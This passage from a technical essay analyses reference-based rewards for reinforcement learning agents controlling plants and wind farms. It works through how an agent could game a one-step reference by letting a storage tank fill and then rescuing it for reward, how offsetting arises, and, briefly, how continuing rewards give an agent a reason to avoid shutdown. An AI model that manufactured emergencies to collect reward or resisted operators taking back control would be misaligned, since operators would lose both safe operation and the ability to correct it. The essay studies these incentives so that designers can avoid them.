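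The most worrying incentive is to let problems build up. For example, if a tank fills slowly, the agent might be able to open a drain at any time without lowering the indicator, or wait until the tank is one step from overflowing. Doing nothing would then lower the indicator by 100, while running an emergency pump would lower it by 10, so the agent earns −10 − (−100) = +90 for using the pump. An agent that drains the tank early earns 0, because at each step skipping its latest action would have done no harm. If the tank takes ten steps to fill, the agent can collect 90 every ten steps while the indicator falls by 10 each time. A particular learning agent might not discover this best policy, but it would only need to drain too late and use the pump once to receive the large reward.

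### Simulating both branches further ahead

The remedy for delayed effects is to simulate forward both with and without the latest action, keeping the agent inactive afterwards in both branches. Researchers who study side effects call these simulations inaction rollouts. For a KPI, the reward is the difference between its discounted totals in the two branches.

Let s(t) be the plant's state after step t, and let V0(s) be the expected discounted KPI total from state s if the agent never acts again. The reward becomes

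r(t) = k(t) + gamma · V0(s(t)) − V0(s(t−1)).

The first two terms are the future with the latest action and the last term is the future without it. This is the level reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with V0 as the potential. The V0 terms cancel in expectation, apart from the first:

rollout return = level return − V0(s(0)).

V0(s(0)) is the expected value of never acting, which is also the total that the episode-long reference subtracts. With full rollouts, any given policy therefore has the same expected return under the one-step reference as under the episode-long reference. The underlying identity is the performance difference lemma, which researchers trace to Kakade and Langford in 2002. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it by the same kind of cancellation.

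The table applies this to the examples without discounting, assuming that the improvement to 105 lasts 100 steps, that an idle tank would overflow once during the episode, and that a single drain or rescue would prevent the overflow.

| Behaviour | One-step reward, no rollouts | One-step reward, full rollouts | True gain over an idle plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the KPI from 100 to 105 and hold it | 5 | 500 | 500 |
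| Clean the heat exchanger | −20 | 80 | 80 |
| Drain the tank early | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rescue the tank at the last moment | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Rollouts do change the timing of the reward. The agent that raises the KPI to 105 receives the full reward of 500 at the first step, whereas under the episode-long reference it receives 5 at each of 100 steps.

The equality requires rollouts that run to the end of the episode, or far enough ahead for discounting to make the rest negligible. Shorter rollouts make cleaning the heat exchanger look worthwhile only if they extend more than 20 steps past the cleaning, so each real step requires dozens of simulated ones. Comparing the branches at a single later moment takes less computation. Krakovna and colleagues describe such a method by Turner and colleagues and note that it misses any effect after that moment. For a KPI, it would also miss earlier effects.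 A comparison ten steps after the cleaning would show a gain of 1 and leave out the 20 units already lost.

Lindner and colleagues raise a different objection, that an agent simulated as inactive after its latest action can jump but can't prepare to land. In a plant, starting a second pump may save energy only if the agent then slows the first, so the rollout shows a loss for starting the second pump. This is tolerable for a KPI reward with full rollouts, because the agent recovers the loss when it slows the first pump. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction. If a designer did this only in the branch with the agent's action, the agent would earn credit for the same future rescue at every step before the rescue, which would again give it a reason to let the tank fill.

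### What research on side effects found

Researchers on side effects studied no-action references before anyone appears to have analysed them for plant KPIs. Some of their findings don't carry over, because their penalties apply whether a disturbance helps or harms people, while a KPI reward is positive when the KPI improves and negative when it worsens.

Lindner and colleagues use a chemical plant to illustrate the problem. An agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste relative to an idle plant. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the agent may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless waste. If the penalty weight is large, the agent shuts the plant down, and if it is small, the agent keeps using the toxic reaction. A KPI that measured the harm of the waste would distinguish the two reactions.

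The best-known finding is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. If the reference is the agent doing nothing for the whole episode, the vase breaks in the reference, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalised at every remaining step. With several of the penalties they tested, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, agents with two of these penalties scored 0, averaged over 20 training runs, while an agent without any penalty scored 0.98. Agents performed well with all the penalties that used a one-step reference, because they were penalised at most once for removing the vase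 and had nothing to gain by putting it back.

An agent with a signed KPI reward would not offset its rescue of the vase by putting it back. If the KPI is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken, then from the moment the vase would have broken without the agent's action, the agent's KPI is 1 above the reference at every step. Putting the vase back would forfeit that reward. To prevent offsetting, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the agent be rewarded in every state where the task is complete. A KPI that the operator reads at every step already does much the same. Offsetting could return if a designer rewarded an improvement only once and added a separate penalty for changing the plant.

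Lindner and colleagues object that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. This applies to a plant, because under the episode-long reference an agent that adds 5 per step loses 5 for every step in which operators take back control. Lindner and colleagues also point out that many tasks have no moment of completion, so it is hard to say which states deserve the reward. A plant has no such moment either, but this difficulty doesn't arise there because the KPI determines the reward.

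The 2020 paper also shows why removing every incentive to offset is a mistake. In its example, an agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. With a one-step reference and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the episode-long reference.

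With a signed KPI and full rollouts, the agent does get the refund. If the vase is worth 100, the agent loses 100 by opening the door and earns 100 by closing it, apart from discounting. Without rollouts, there is no penalty for opening the door, and the agent earns the 100 only if it closes the door just before the vase falls, as with the tank.

In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant example, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Two kinds of penalty that used the starting state as the reference led agents to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would change the world irreversibly. Subtracting a KPI's starting value from the reward does not have this effect, because the value is a constant and does not change how policies rank.

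How to treat chance also matters less for a signed KPI. The 2020 paper gives the example of a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. To stop an agent from interfering, the paper proposes comparing it with the particular course of events that would have occurred, not with an average over all of them. For an episode-long KPI, the agent can't change either reference, so the choice affects noise but not the best policy.

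*Low impact agency* suggests a compromise for penalties, in which the no-action world starts at the beginning of a fixed window. It argues that undoing a recent change is often useful, while reversing an old one can harm people who have since made decisions based on it. The storage tank example shows a drawback of using such a window for a KPI reward, because the agent can influence each new starting point.

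### Recent uses of inaction values

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a penalty and a signed reward in one agent. Its grid world is based on a Chinese story about a boy who breaks a vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step, and can smash vats. It also learns value functions for a set of random reward functions and compares the value of each action with the value of doing nothing for one step. One extra reward term penalises only losses relative to doing nothing, while the other counts both gains and losses from the position of the other person in the grid.

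In a layout where saving the trapped person required a detour, agents with only the penalty never made the rescue. Agents with the signed term made it in 99.8 percent of cases, with or without the penalty. In a simple layout with nobody trapped, 99.5 percent of vats survived under the penalty and 0.7 percent under the signed term alone. The penalty for losses therefore protected the surroundings, but only the signed comparison motivated improvement. The experiment could not show whether agents had an incentive to create emergencies, because they had no way to trap anyone else.

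*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* builds on attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues that penalises actions for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. It replaces the fixed penalty weight with one adjusted during operation and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The difference between a KPI and its no-action value needs no such weight, because both are in the same units. A plant operator who wanted a separate limit on side effects would still have to set a weight for it. In a related reward for teams of agents, each agent's reference is the team's result without that agent.

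### When inaction is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction is especially problematic for the one-step reference, because the inaction can begin in the middle of a manoeuvre. The episode-long reference can have a similar problem. If an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example of a penalty measured against a no-action reference. On a winding road, a car will crash at almost any moment if its driver does nothing, so an agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. With a signed reward, the agent would still prefer not to spill the coffee. If a crash lowers the performance indicator by 100 and a spill lowers it by 1, steering earns 99 with the spill and 100 without it. But the agent earns about 100 at every bend and nothing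 on a straight road, so under a one-step reference it has reason to seek out bends.

Under the episode-long reference, a dangerous default does not change the best policy, because k_never is a constant however disastrous it is. But it does make the reward a misleading measure of performance. Comparing the total with zero amounts to using what Marklund and colleagues call baseline value, the line between beneficial and harmful performance. They contrast this with the side-effect literature, where the baseline is used to measure impact. If the idle plant would have exploded in the first hour, almost any agent will score far above that line.

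A one-step reference needs a default that can handle any state the agent leaves the system in. In the tank example, suppose that "no action" means letting the old level controller act, and that this controller would drain a nearly full tank with a loss of 12. The last-moment rescue then earns 2 instead of 90. The agent still gains slightly by waiting, because its reward for the rescue is the default's loss minus its own. That gain would disappear only if the default handled the nearly full tank with as little loss as the agent does and the reference were exact. If the no-action value is estimated, the agent can also learn to seek out states where the estimate is too low.

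## Noise in the reward and stability of learning

If weather and demand move the KPI by 10 in either direction while a good action adds 5, the agent needs many trials to detect the action's effect. Subtracting a reference can cancel part of the disturbance. But the reference is also noisy, and a poorly chosen one makes the reward noisier than the KPI alone.

### When subtraction reduces noise

The usual measures of noise are the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation. For a KPI k and a reference b,

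Var(k − b) = Var(k) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(k, b).

The variance of k − b is Var(k) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(k, b), where the covariance, Cov(k, b), is positive when k and b tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting b from k therefore reduces the variance only if Var(b) is less than 2 Cov(k, b). When k and b have equal variances, their correlation has to exceed one half. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) applies this formula to online recommendations, where a company wants to know how much a new policy would improve on the current one.

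Suppose disturbances give the KPI a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. The reward subtracts a reference KPI from a parallel simulation of the plant with no agent action. If the reference has the same variance and a correlation of 0.98 with the KPI, the difference has a variance of 100 + 100 − 196 = 4, or a standard deviation of 2. If the simulation's disturbances are independent of the plant's, the variance is 200, which is worse than the 100 with no reference.

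A moving average can cancel a disturbance only if the disturbance lasts. If disturbances have a variance of 100 and are independent from step to step, an exponential average has a variance of 100 · alpha/(2 − alpha), or 5.3 for an alpha of 0.1, and is uncorrelated with the new reading. Subtracting the average therefore raises the variance of the reward by about 5 percent.

Most weather does last. In the simplest model, a first-order autoregressive process, each disturbance equals phi times the previous one plus a fresh surprise. Phi is the correlation between neighbouring steps, and disturbances j steps apart have a correlation of phi^j. Adding up the weights in the average gives

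Var(m) = 100 · alpha/(2 − alpha) · (1 + (1 − alpha) · phi) / (1 − (1 − alpha) · phi),

Cov(k, m) = 100 · alpha · phi / (1 − (1 − alpha) · phi),

and therefore

Var(k − m) = 100 · 2(1 − phi) / [(2 − alpha)(1 − (1 − alpha) · phi)].

This equals 100 at the break-even correlation, phi = 1/(3 − alpha), which is 0.34 when alpha is 0.1 and rises to 0.5 for the previous-value reference.

| Reference | Standard deviation of reward, phi = 0 | phi = 0.5 | phi = 0.99 |
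|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential average, alpha = 0.1 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| Previous value | 14.1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Parallel simulation, correlation 0.98 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Noise in the whole return

The table shows the noise in a single reward, and by that measure the previous-value reference does even better than the parallel simulation in slow weather. But an agent that plans ahead has to compare returns. On every run of the plant, the moving-average return equals the level return times the share c, minus a constant, so the noise in the return shrinks by the same factor as the agent's incentive.

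The next table compares the two for an agent that permanently raises the KPI by 5, with gamma and phi both set to 0.99. The agent knows the weather at the start, so the noise comes only from surprises after that. Errors in the parallel simulation are as persistent as the weather.

| Reward | Value of the improvement | Standard deviation of the return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 500 | 502 | 1.0 |
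| Exponential average, alpha = 0.1 | 46 | 46 | 1.0 |
| Previous value | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Episode-long no-action | 500 | 100 | 5.0 |

The moving averages do not change the signal-to-noise ratio. The parallel simulation raises it fivefold, so the agent would need about 25 times fewer runs to detect a difference, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio. If the simulation's errors were independent from step to step, the noise in the return would be only 14.

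### Running two plants through the same weather

These gains depend on the simulated plants sharing the same disturbances, a technique called common random numbers. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested it on a simulated economy of 100 households in which a learning program set taxes. Each pair of runs used the same random number generator seed, one run with a universal basic income and one without. Over 22 seeds, the outcomes of the paired runs had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In the case with the highest correlation, pairing made the confidence interval for the effect on GDP per head ten times narrower. Sharma also warns that a negative correlation would make paired runs less precise than independent ones.

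However, reusing a seed is not enough. The seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs a random event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated epidemic. If the first person catches the disease, the program uses the second number to draw an incubation time and the third to determine whether the second person falls ill. If a vaccine protects the first person, the program skips the incubation draw and uses the second number for the second person. This shift can change whether the second person falls ill, even if the vaccine has no effect on that person's risk.

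The same thing can happen in a plant simulator. If the agent prevents a pump failure, the program doesn't draw a repair time, and every random gust of wind after that differs between the two plants. Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "wind at step 412", so that skipped events leave the others unchanged. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) supports this approach. It finds higher correlations between paired simulations of maternal health when each random number is tied to an event than when all the numbers come from one central stream.

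Labelling events requires judging which ones are the same. If the agent runs a pump for 30 hours a week and the idle plant runs it for 50, a random failure could be assigned to a particular Tuesday or to the pump's fortieth hour of operation. Buffalo and colleagues regard this choice as a modelling decision that software cannot make automatically.

A designer who uses common random numbers to compute a KPI reward has both KPI records and can estimate their variances and covariance directly. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats textbook advice that the only way to measure the benefit of common random numbers is to rerun the simulations without them, which seems too strict for a KPI reward.

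Two simulated plants with the same weather may still diverge if their dynamics are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the agent turns a wind turbine and changes the airflow behind it by a thousandth of its normal variation. If the difference doubles every ten seconds, it will be about as large as the normal variation after 100 seconds. The two simulated farms will then have the same incoming wind but unrelated eddies.

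A similar problem occurs in weather forecasting, where researchers change one condition in a model and compare the result with an unchanged run. *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments* (Ancell, 2017) reports that such changes create numerical noise that spreads faster than any real physical process. The noise is probably harmless where dry dynamics dominate, but Ancell found that it can grow rapidly within convection, which makes researchers more likely to mistake it for a real effect.

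In a plant, whether subtracting the reference reduces noise depends on how much of the KPI's variance comes from weather that also affects the reference. For a KPI with a standard deviation of 10, if shared weather accounts for 80 percent of the variance and unrelated eddies for 20 percent, the correlation between the KPI and the reference is 0.8 and the reward has a standard deviation of 6.3. If weather accounts for only 30 percent, the reward's standard deviation is 11.8, so subtracting the reference adds noise.

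The designer can average several idle runs with the same weather but different eddies. In the 80 percent case, ten runs lower the standard deviation from 6.3 to 4.7. The designer can also subtract only part of the reference. Subtracting a fraction equal to the correlation leaves a variance of 100 · (1 − correlation²), which is never above 100. In the 30 percent case, this lowers the standard deviation from 11.8 to 9.5. Subtracting only part of the episode-long reference does not change the best policy, because the agent cannot influence that reference.

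Some evidence from live systems suggests that training on a difference is useful. Jeunen and Ustimenko trained one recommendation policy for a short-video platform on its estimated value and another on its estimated improvement over the existing policy. In two-week tests, the first raised the platform's target measure by 0.04 to 0.27 percent and the second by 0.14 to 0.32 percent. The ranges overlap, and the second test had more than twice as many users, so the results don't establish which method was better.

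### What a value function already removes

Most learning programs subtract a reference value even when the reward is the indicator's level rather than its change. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if the return after it exceeded a learner baseline, and less likely if it fell short. The baseline is usually the value function's estimate for the current state. If the state includes today's weather, the agent gets no credit for starting in a mild spell.

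In the example with a phi of 0.99, the level return has a standard deviation of 707 when the starting weather is unknown. Including the weather in the value function's input lowers this to 502. The remaining variation comes from future weather, which no state can contain.

Subtracting a moving average cannot remove the surprise in the next KPI reading either. The average m(t − 1) is already fixed when the agent acts, so the surprise has a standard deviation of 1.4 with or without the subtraction. The moving average therefore reduces noise only for a learner that ignores recent readings or uses them poorly. A parallel simulation can cancel the surprise because the same weather affects both plants.

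In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) showed how to remove the effect of future luck on learning without changing the reward. Their learner baseline depends on the state and on all the outside inputs that followed, such as gusts of wind or arriving jobs. The program calculates this baseline after the episode, when the inputs have been recorded, and the agent never sees them in advance.

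Using the future in this way does not bias learning. Each update multiplies the return minus the baseline by a direction that makes the chosen action more likely. These directions average to zero over the actions the policy might choose, because the probabilities add up to 1. A baseline that is the same for every action therefore has no effect on the average update. A baseline that uses future inputs meets this condition as long as the agent cannot influence those inputs.

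In one test, an agent sent jobs, which arrived at random and varied greatly in size, to one of two equally fast servers. The best policy is to choose the shorter queue, but an agent with an ordinary value function struggled to learn it because a burst of large jobs could follow a good choice. Using a separate baseline for each sequence of jobs cut the variance of the updates by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33 percent. In three simulated robot tasks, with random wind, floating tiles or a moving target, the new baseline also raised rewards on unseen inputs, by 25 percent in the smallest case and by a factor of three in the largest.

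The drawback is that Mao and colleagues needed to repeat the same input sequences. In one version, they trained ten value functions, each on its own sequence. In another, they adapted a general value function to each new sequence, using half of the runs on that sequence to adjust the baseline for the other half. Training a network directly on the input sequence brought no significant improvement. Inputs are easy to repeat in a simulator, but a real plant cannot rerun a week with the same weather.

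The episode-long no-action reference is closely related to this method. Its discounted total from any step onward depends only on the starting state and the disturbances, so it is a valid learner baseline of the kind that Mao and colleagues describe. A policy-gradient learner gets the same average update whether the designer subtracts the reference in the reward or in the learning algorithm. Mao and colleagues' baseline should usually remove more noise, because it estimates how the agent's current policy would perform under the same disturbances, and a plant with no agent acting may respond quite differently to a disturbance such as a heatwave. But the no-action reference can be computed with a second simulation and doesn't have to be learned.

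### Separating skill from luck

A plant's records may not list every disturbance, but a network can be trained to infer luck from the rest of the episode, as Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) did in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network produces a summary that helps predict the return, and the predicted return serves as the baseline. A second network predicts the agent's action from the summary. Training makes the action as hard as possible to predict, because a baseline that contained traces of the action would cancel some of its effect. If the summary is independent of the action, subtracting this baseline from the return leaves no more variance than subtracting an ordinary value function.

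In one test, the agent had to pick up a key for no reward, collect ten apples in the next room, and then use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. In each episode, the apples were all worth either 1 or 10, chosen at random, so collecting all ten gave either 10 or 100. This difference hid the effect of the key. A standard agent needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80 percent of the time, while agents with the new method learned the task quickly and consistently. In another test, which mixed up to six tasks within an episode, agents with the new method solved every task in under 500 million steps, while the standard agent still failed at the low-reward tasks after 2 billion.

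The method can lower performance when the reward contains very little noise, as it did in a simple one-step task. Mesnard and colleagues explain that the summary retained some information about the action, so the agent attributed part of its own results to chance. A no-action simulation avoids this error if the agent cannot affect the disturbances used in the simulation.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) simulate the alternatives instead. They repeat an episode with some of the agent's actions replaced by those of a default policy, then divide the difference in return among the actions using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain. The variance of each action's credit is proportional to 1 minus the correlation between the simulated returns, the same factor as in the parallel simulation.

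The first test of the method was a 100-step task in which the first action chose between a branch where the last action determined the reward and one where chance did. Without added noise, several of the ten rival methods matched or outperformed the new method. When every reward had random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method outperformed all ten, including Mesnard and colleagues' method. It used twice as many simulated steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In a second task, with 16 extra simulations per episode, it needed the fewest episodes but not the least simulation overall.

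These results apply only partly to plants, for two reasons. First, the program draws fresh noise whenever a simulated episode reaches a state that differs from the original, so the correlation falls as the paths separate. A plant simulator can keep using the same weather, because weather does not depend on the plant's state. Second, Li and colleagues used the agent's current policy as the default during training, so the credit measures whether an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour. A no-action reference instead measures the gain over an idle plant.

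### Averages inside the learner

If the KPI stays near 100 and gamma is 0.99, every state has a value near 10,000. The learner has to estimate this value accurately before it can detect a difference of 5 between two actions. Both kinds of reference can shrink the value, but a designer can also shrink it without changing the reward.

Reward centering subtracts the running average of the reward inside the learning algorithm. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with three states that an agent visits in a cycle, earning a reward of 3 once per cycle. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Centering removes the 100 they share, leaving 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, and keeps the differences between them the same.

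The centred reward can be exactly the same number as a moving-average reward. The learner uses it differently, however. In Q-learning, a common method that estimates a value for each action in each state, the update is

new target = reward − average + gamma · (best value in the next state).

The next state's value does not depend on the current average, so the learner does not penalize an action for raising later averages. It treats the average as a constant, and its estimate of the average is meant to settle as learning proceeds. If a program instead used a fast-moving average (alpha of 0.1) and judged each action by the full return of centred rewards, subtracting the raised average from later rewards would count against the earlier improvements, and the ratchet would reappear.

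Naik and colleagues tested centering on a queuing task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. With ordinary Q-learning, typical learned values rose from 4.8 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 1,434 at 0.999. With centering, they stayed below 0.6. Over 50 runs, centering performed at least as well as ordinary Q-learning at every discount factor, and its performance did not decline as the discount factor approached 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which policy is best, but constants between −8 and 8 greatly changed how ordinary Q-learning performed. They made little difference with centering.

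They found similar patterns in simulated tasks that involved moving a puck, balancing a pendulum and catching fruit. Some of the benefit of subtracting any reference from a plant's reward may therefore come from removing a large constant. Centering also does this, without altering the incentives. But it doesn't remove the effect of a cold spell on the reward, because it subtracts the same average in all weather.

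A moving-average reference can also be inaccurate when the agent learns from records in which another controller ran the plant, because the average reward in those records can differ from the agent's own. In one of the tests by Naik and colleagues, the simple running average settled near 0.5 when the correct figure was 0.25. An error of this size shifts every value by 0.25/(1 − gamma), or 25 when gamma is 0.99. The shift does not change the ranking of actions, but it can slow learning. Updating the average from the learner's prediction errors instead of the raw rewards brought it much closer to the correct figure.

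Centering is also unsuitable for tasks whose length the agent can influence. If an agent receives a reward of -1 per step until it reaches a goal, centering turns every reward into 0 and removes the incentive to reach it quickly. A plant that runs continuously does not have this problem.

Average-reward methods drop discounting. The agent maximises its long-run average reward and values each state by how much the rewards that follow exceed that average. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early justification for subtracting the average in policy-gradient methods. They proved that the constant baseline with the least variance approaches the average reward as gamma approaches 1. In a three-state test, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average at a gamma of 0.4 and very near the average at 0.99. Their algorithm weights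 all past rewards equally, so each new reward changes the average less and less, whereas an exponential average with a fixed alpha gives every new reward the same weight and so keeps fluctuating.

### When the reference moves during training

A moving-average reward depends on the average of past indicator values, which the plant's sensors do not measure. Suppose the indicator is 105 on two occasions with identical weather. If the average is 100 on the first and 110 on the second, the agent earns +5 and then −5 for the same action in the same situation. A value function that takes only the plant's state as input must give the same estimate for both.

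The remedy for an exponential average is to add m to the agent's observations. A fixed window requires adding all N readings, because the agent needs them to know how the average will change as old ones drop out. The episode-long no-action reference also depends on the hidden state of the idle plant. But at any given step the reference is the same for every action, so leaving it out of the observations adds noise without favouring one action over another.

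Hidden averages cause more trouble when the learner reuses old data. Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose that early in training, an action that brought the KPI to 103 received a reward of +3 because the average was 100. Later the average has risen to 105, and a better action that brings the KPI to 104 receives −1. A learner that trains on both records without the averages will rate the worse action higher.

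When rewards are measured against a moving average, storing that average in each observation keeps old records valid, because a reward recorded at an average of 100 remains correct for a plant whose average is 100. With a simulated no-action reference, old records stay comparable as long as the simulator and the default action don't change. For example, if the idle plant would have run at 100 on two occasions and the agent's actions brought it to 103 and 104, those actions earn +3 and +4.

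A moving reference also makes training harder to monitor. The reward may fall only because the average has caught up with an improvement, so engineers need to watch the KPI itself.

A longer average smooths out more noise but reacts more slowly when conditions change. If the KPI drifts by g per step, an exponential average lags g/alpha behind the next reading, while a window of N readings lags g · (N + 1)/2. For example, if fouling lowers the KPI by 0.1 per step and independent noise has a standard deviation of 10, averaging over a window of 100 readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1 but introduces a lag of about 5.

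| Alpha | Lag behind the KPI | Noise in the average | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The combined error, the square root of the sum of the squares, is lowest at an alpha of about 0.07. If the KPI drifted ten times faster, the best alpha would be about 0.3. But alpha also determines what share of its incentive to improve the KPI the agent keeps. With a gamma of 0.99, raising alpha from 0.07 to 0.3 to follow the faster drift would lower that share from 13 to 3 percent.

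## Experiments on simulated wind farms

Researchers have rewarded agents on simulated wind farms against both kinds of reference, and their experiments come closest to testing these derivations. *WindGym* (Nilsen, Quick and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source simulator with three ready-made rewards: raw power, baseline-normalised power and delta-power. Raw power is a level reward, and baseline-normalised power compares the farm with one that has no agent. The name "delta-power" suggests a change from earlier readings, but the paper gives no formula for it and reports no experiment that compares the three rewards. The evidence therefore comes from separate studies, each with its own farm, simulator and learning method.

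### Wakes, steering and greedy control

A turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, so turbines standing in the wake produce less. Plesner (2024), in the Delft master's thesis *Influence Based Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Wake Control*, puts the loss at 7 to 13 percent of a farm's energy. The loss depends heavily on the wind direction. In a simulated hexagon of turbines with one in the middle, output fell by about 30 percent when the wind blew along the most tightly packed rows.

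Wake steering turns an upstream turbine slightly away from the wind, by an angle called yaw, so that its wake drifts sideways and can miss the turbine behind it. The turned turbine loses some power, but the farm's total output rises if the turbines behind it gain more than that. In a three-turbine example from *How to craft a deep reinforcement learning policy* (Kadoche, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), turning the first two turbines raises the farm's output by 14 percent.

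Most wind farms don't steer wakes. They use greedy control, in which each turbine keeps turning to face the wind, regardless of the effect on the turbines behind it. Designers usually treat greedy control as "no action", even though the turbines are still moving to follow the wind.

### Rewarding each rise in power

Stanfel, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Reinforcement Learning Yaw Control Approach*, simulated three turbines in a row, in a steady wind of 8 metres per second blowing along the row. Each turbine was a separate agent that could turn one small step either way or stay put. Its score was its own power plus that of the turbines behind it. Stanfel's thesis on the same approach, *A distributed reinforcement learning framework for wind farm energy capture maximization* (2020), explains that this scoring keeps turbines from acting greedily.

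The reward was +1 if the score had risen since the previous step by more than a small margin, −1 if it had fallen by more than that margin, and 0 otherwise. This reward uses the previous value as its reference and keeps only the sign of the change, so it can reward a sawtooth pattern in which the score rises in many small steps and then falls in one large one. A single turbine could hardly exploit this here, because it turns back in steps as small as those it took on the way out and so loses a point for every point it gained.

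Stanfel and colleagues first simulated wakes that reached downwind turbines instantly, as they do in FLORIS, a widely used simulator that calculates a farm's power once the air has settled. The agents raised output by 8.2 percent over greedy control, as much as FLORIS's optimisation routine did. When the researchers then delayed each wake by the time the wind takes to travel between turbines, the same agents achieved no gain.

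Steering reduces power immediately and increases it only later. Suppose a greedy farm produces 100 units of power, turning a turbine immediately lowers its output by 1, and the turbine behind it gains 3 when the altered wake arrives eight steps later. The farm then produces 99 for eight steps and 102 from the ninth step on. The table shows the agent's reward for turning the turbine once and holding the new angle.

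| Reward | Steps 1 to 8 | Step 9 | Later steps | Discounted total, gamma 0.99 | Discounted total, gamma 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm minus greedy farm | −1 each | +2 | +2 each | +177 | −1.1 |
| Farm minus previous value | −1, then 0 | +3 | 0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Sign of the change | −1, then 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.08 | −1.0 |

With a far-sighted agent, the linear previous-value reward still favours steering, though at a hundredth of the scale. The sign reward doesn't, because the later gain of 3 earns only +1, the same as a gain of 1, so the total for steering is negative for every discount factor below 1. With a third turbine in the row, the front turbine could earn a second +1, but the middle turbine would still have only one turbine behind it, so its rewards would be the same as the front turbine's in a row of two.

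The agents also had trouble crediting rewards to the actions that caused them. Their state included only the wind direction and their own yaw angle, not how recently they had turned. A turbine kept choosing actions while its wake travelled, so the delayed +1 followed whichever action it took eight steps later. A no-action reference would not have solved this, since a farm that has just started steering also produces less power than the greedy farm at first.

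### Waiting for the wake

Stanfel and colleagues restored the gains by adding a delay. When a turbine turns, it sends a lock signal to those behind it, and none of them may turn until the wake should have reached the turbines behind. The first turbine then compares power and receives its reward. In the example above, power would have risen from 100 to 102 by that time, so the reward would be +1. The lock is needed as well as the delay because, if two turbines turned at about the same time, each would later measure the combined result of both moves, with no way to separate their effects.

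With the lock, the previous-value reference is effectively one wake travel time old instead of one step old. This works in steady wind, but the longer wait gives the wind more time to change. Below a turbine's maximum output, power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a 2 percent increase in wind speed during the wait adds about 6 percent to the farm's power. That increase would outweigh a 2 percent gain from steering, and the agent would receive +1 for almost any action.

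This problem hardly arose in Stanfel and colleagues' own simulations, because the wind was constant or changed in occasional steps, conditions they themselves call unrealistic. In one test, the agents were trained for 2,000 iterations without wake delay, then moved to a delayed simulation with a 10-degree error in the measured yaw. They corrected for the error and came close to the best possible power. In another test, the wind speed rose in steps, and the two upstream turbines correctly turned back towards the wind as steering became less useful.

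The follow-up paper *Proof-of-Concept of a Reinforcement Learning Framework for Wind Farm Energy Capture Maximization* (2021) kept the wake delay and added wind that varies over time, but not full turbulence. It compared its method, GARLIC, with a fixed table of yaw angles computed in FLORIS. Later designers mostly scored the farm against greedy control in the same wind instead.

### Nineteen turbines and every wind direction

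Kadoche and colleagues trained one agent to steer 19 turbines in wind from any direction. Each episode covered three hours in 18 steps of ten minutes, with wind speeds between 3 and 10 metres per second. At each step, the agent received the direction each turbine faced, noisy wind readings and a noisy wind forecast for the next three steps, and it could turn each turbine by up to 20 degrees.

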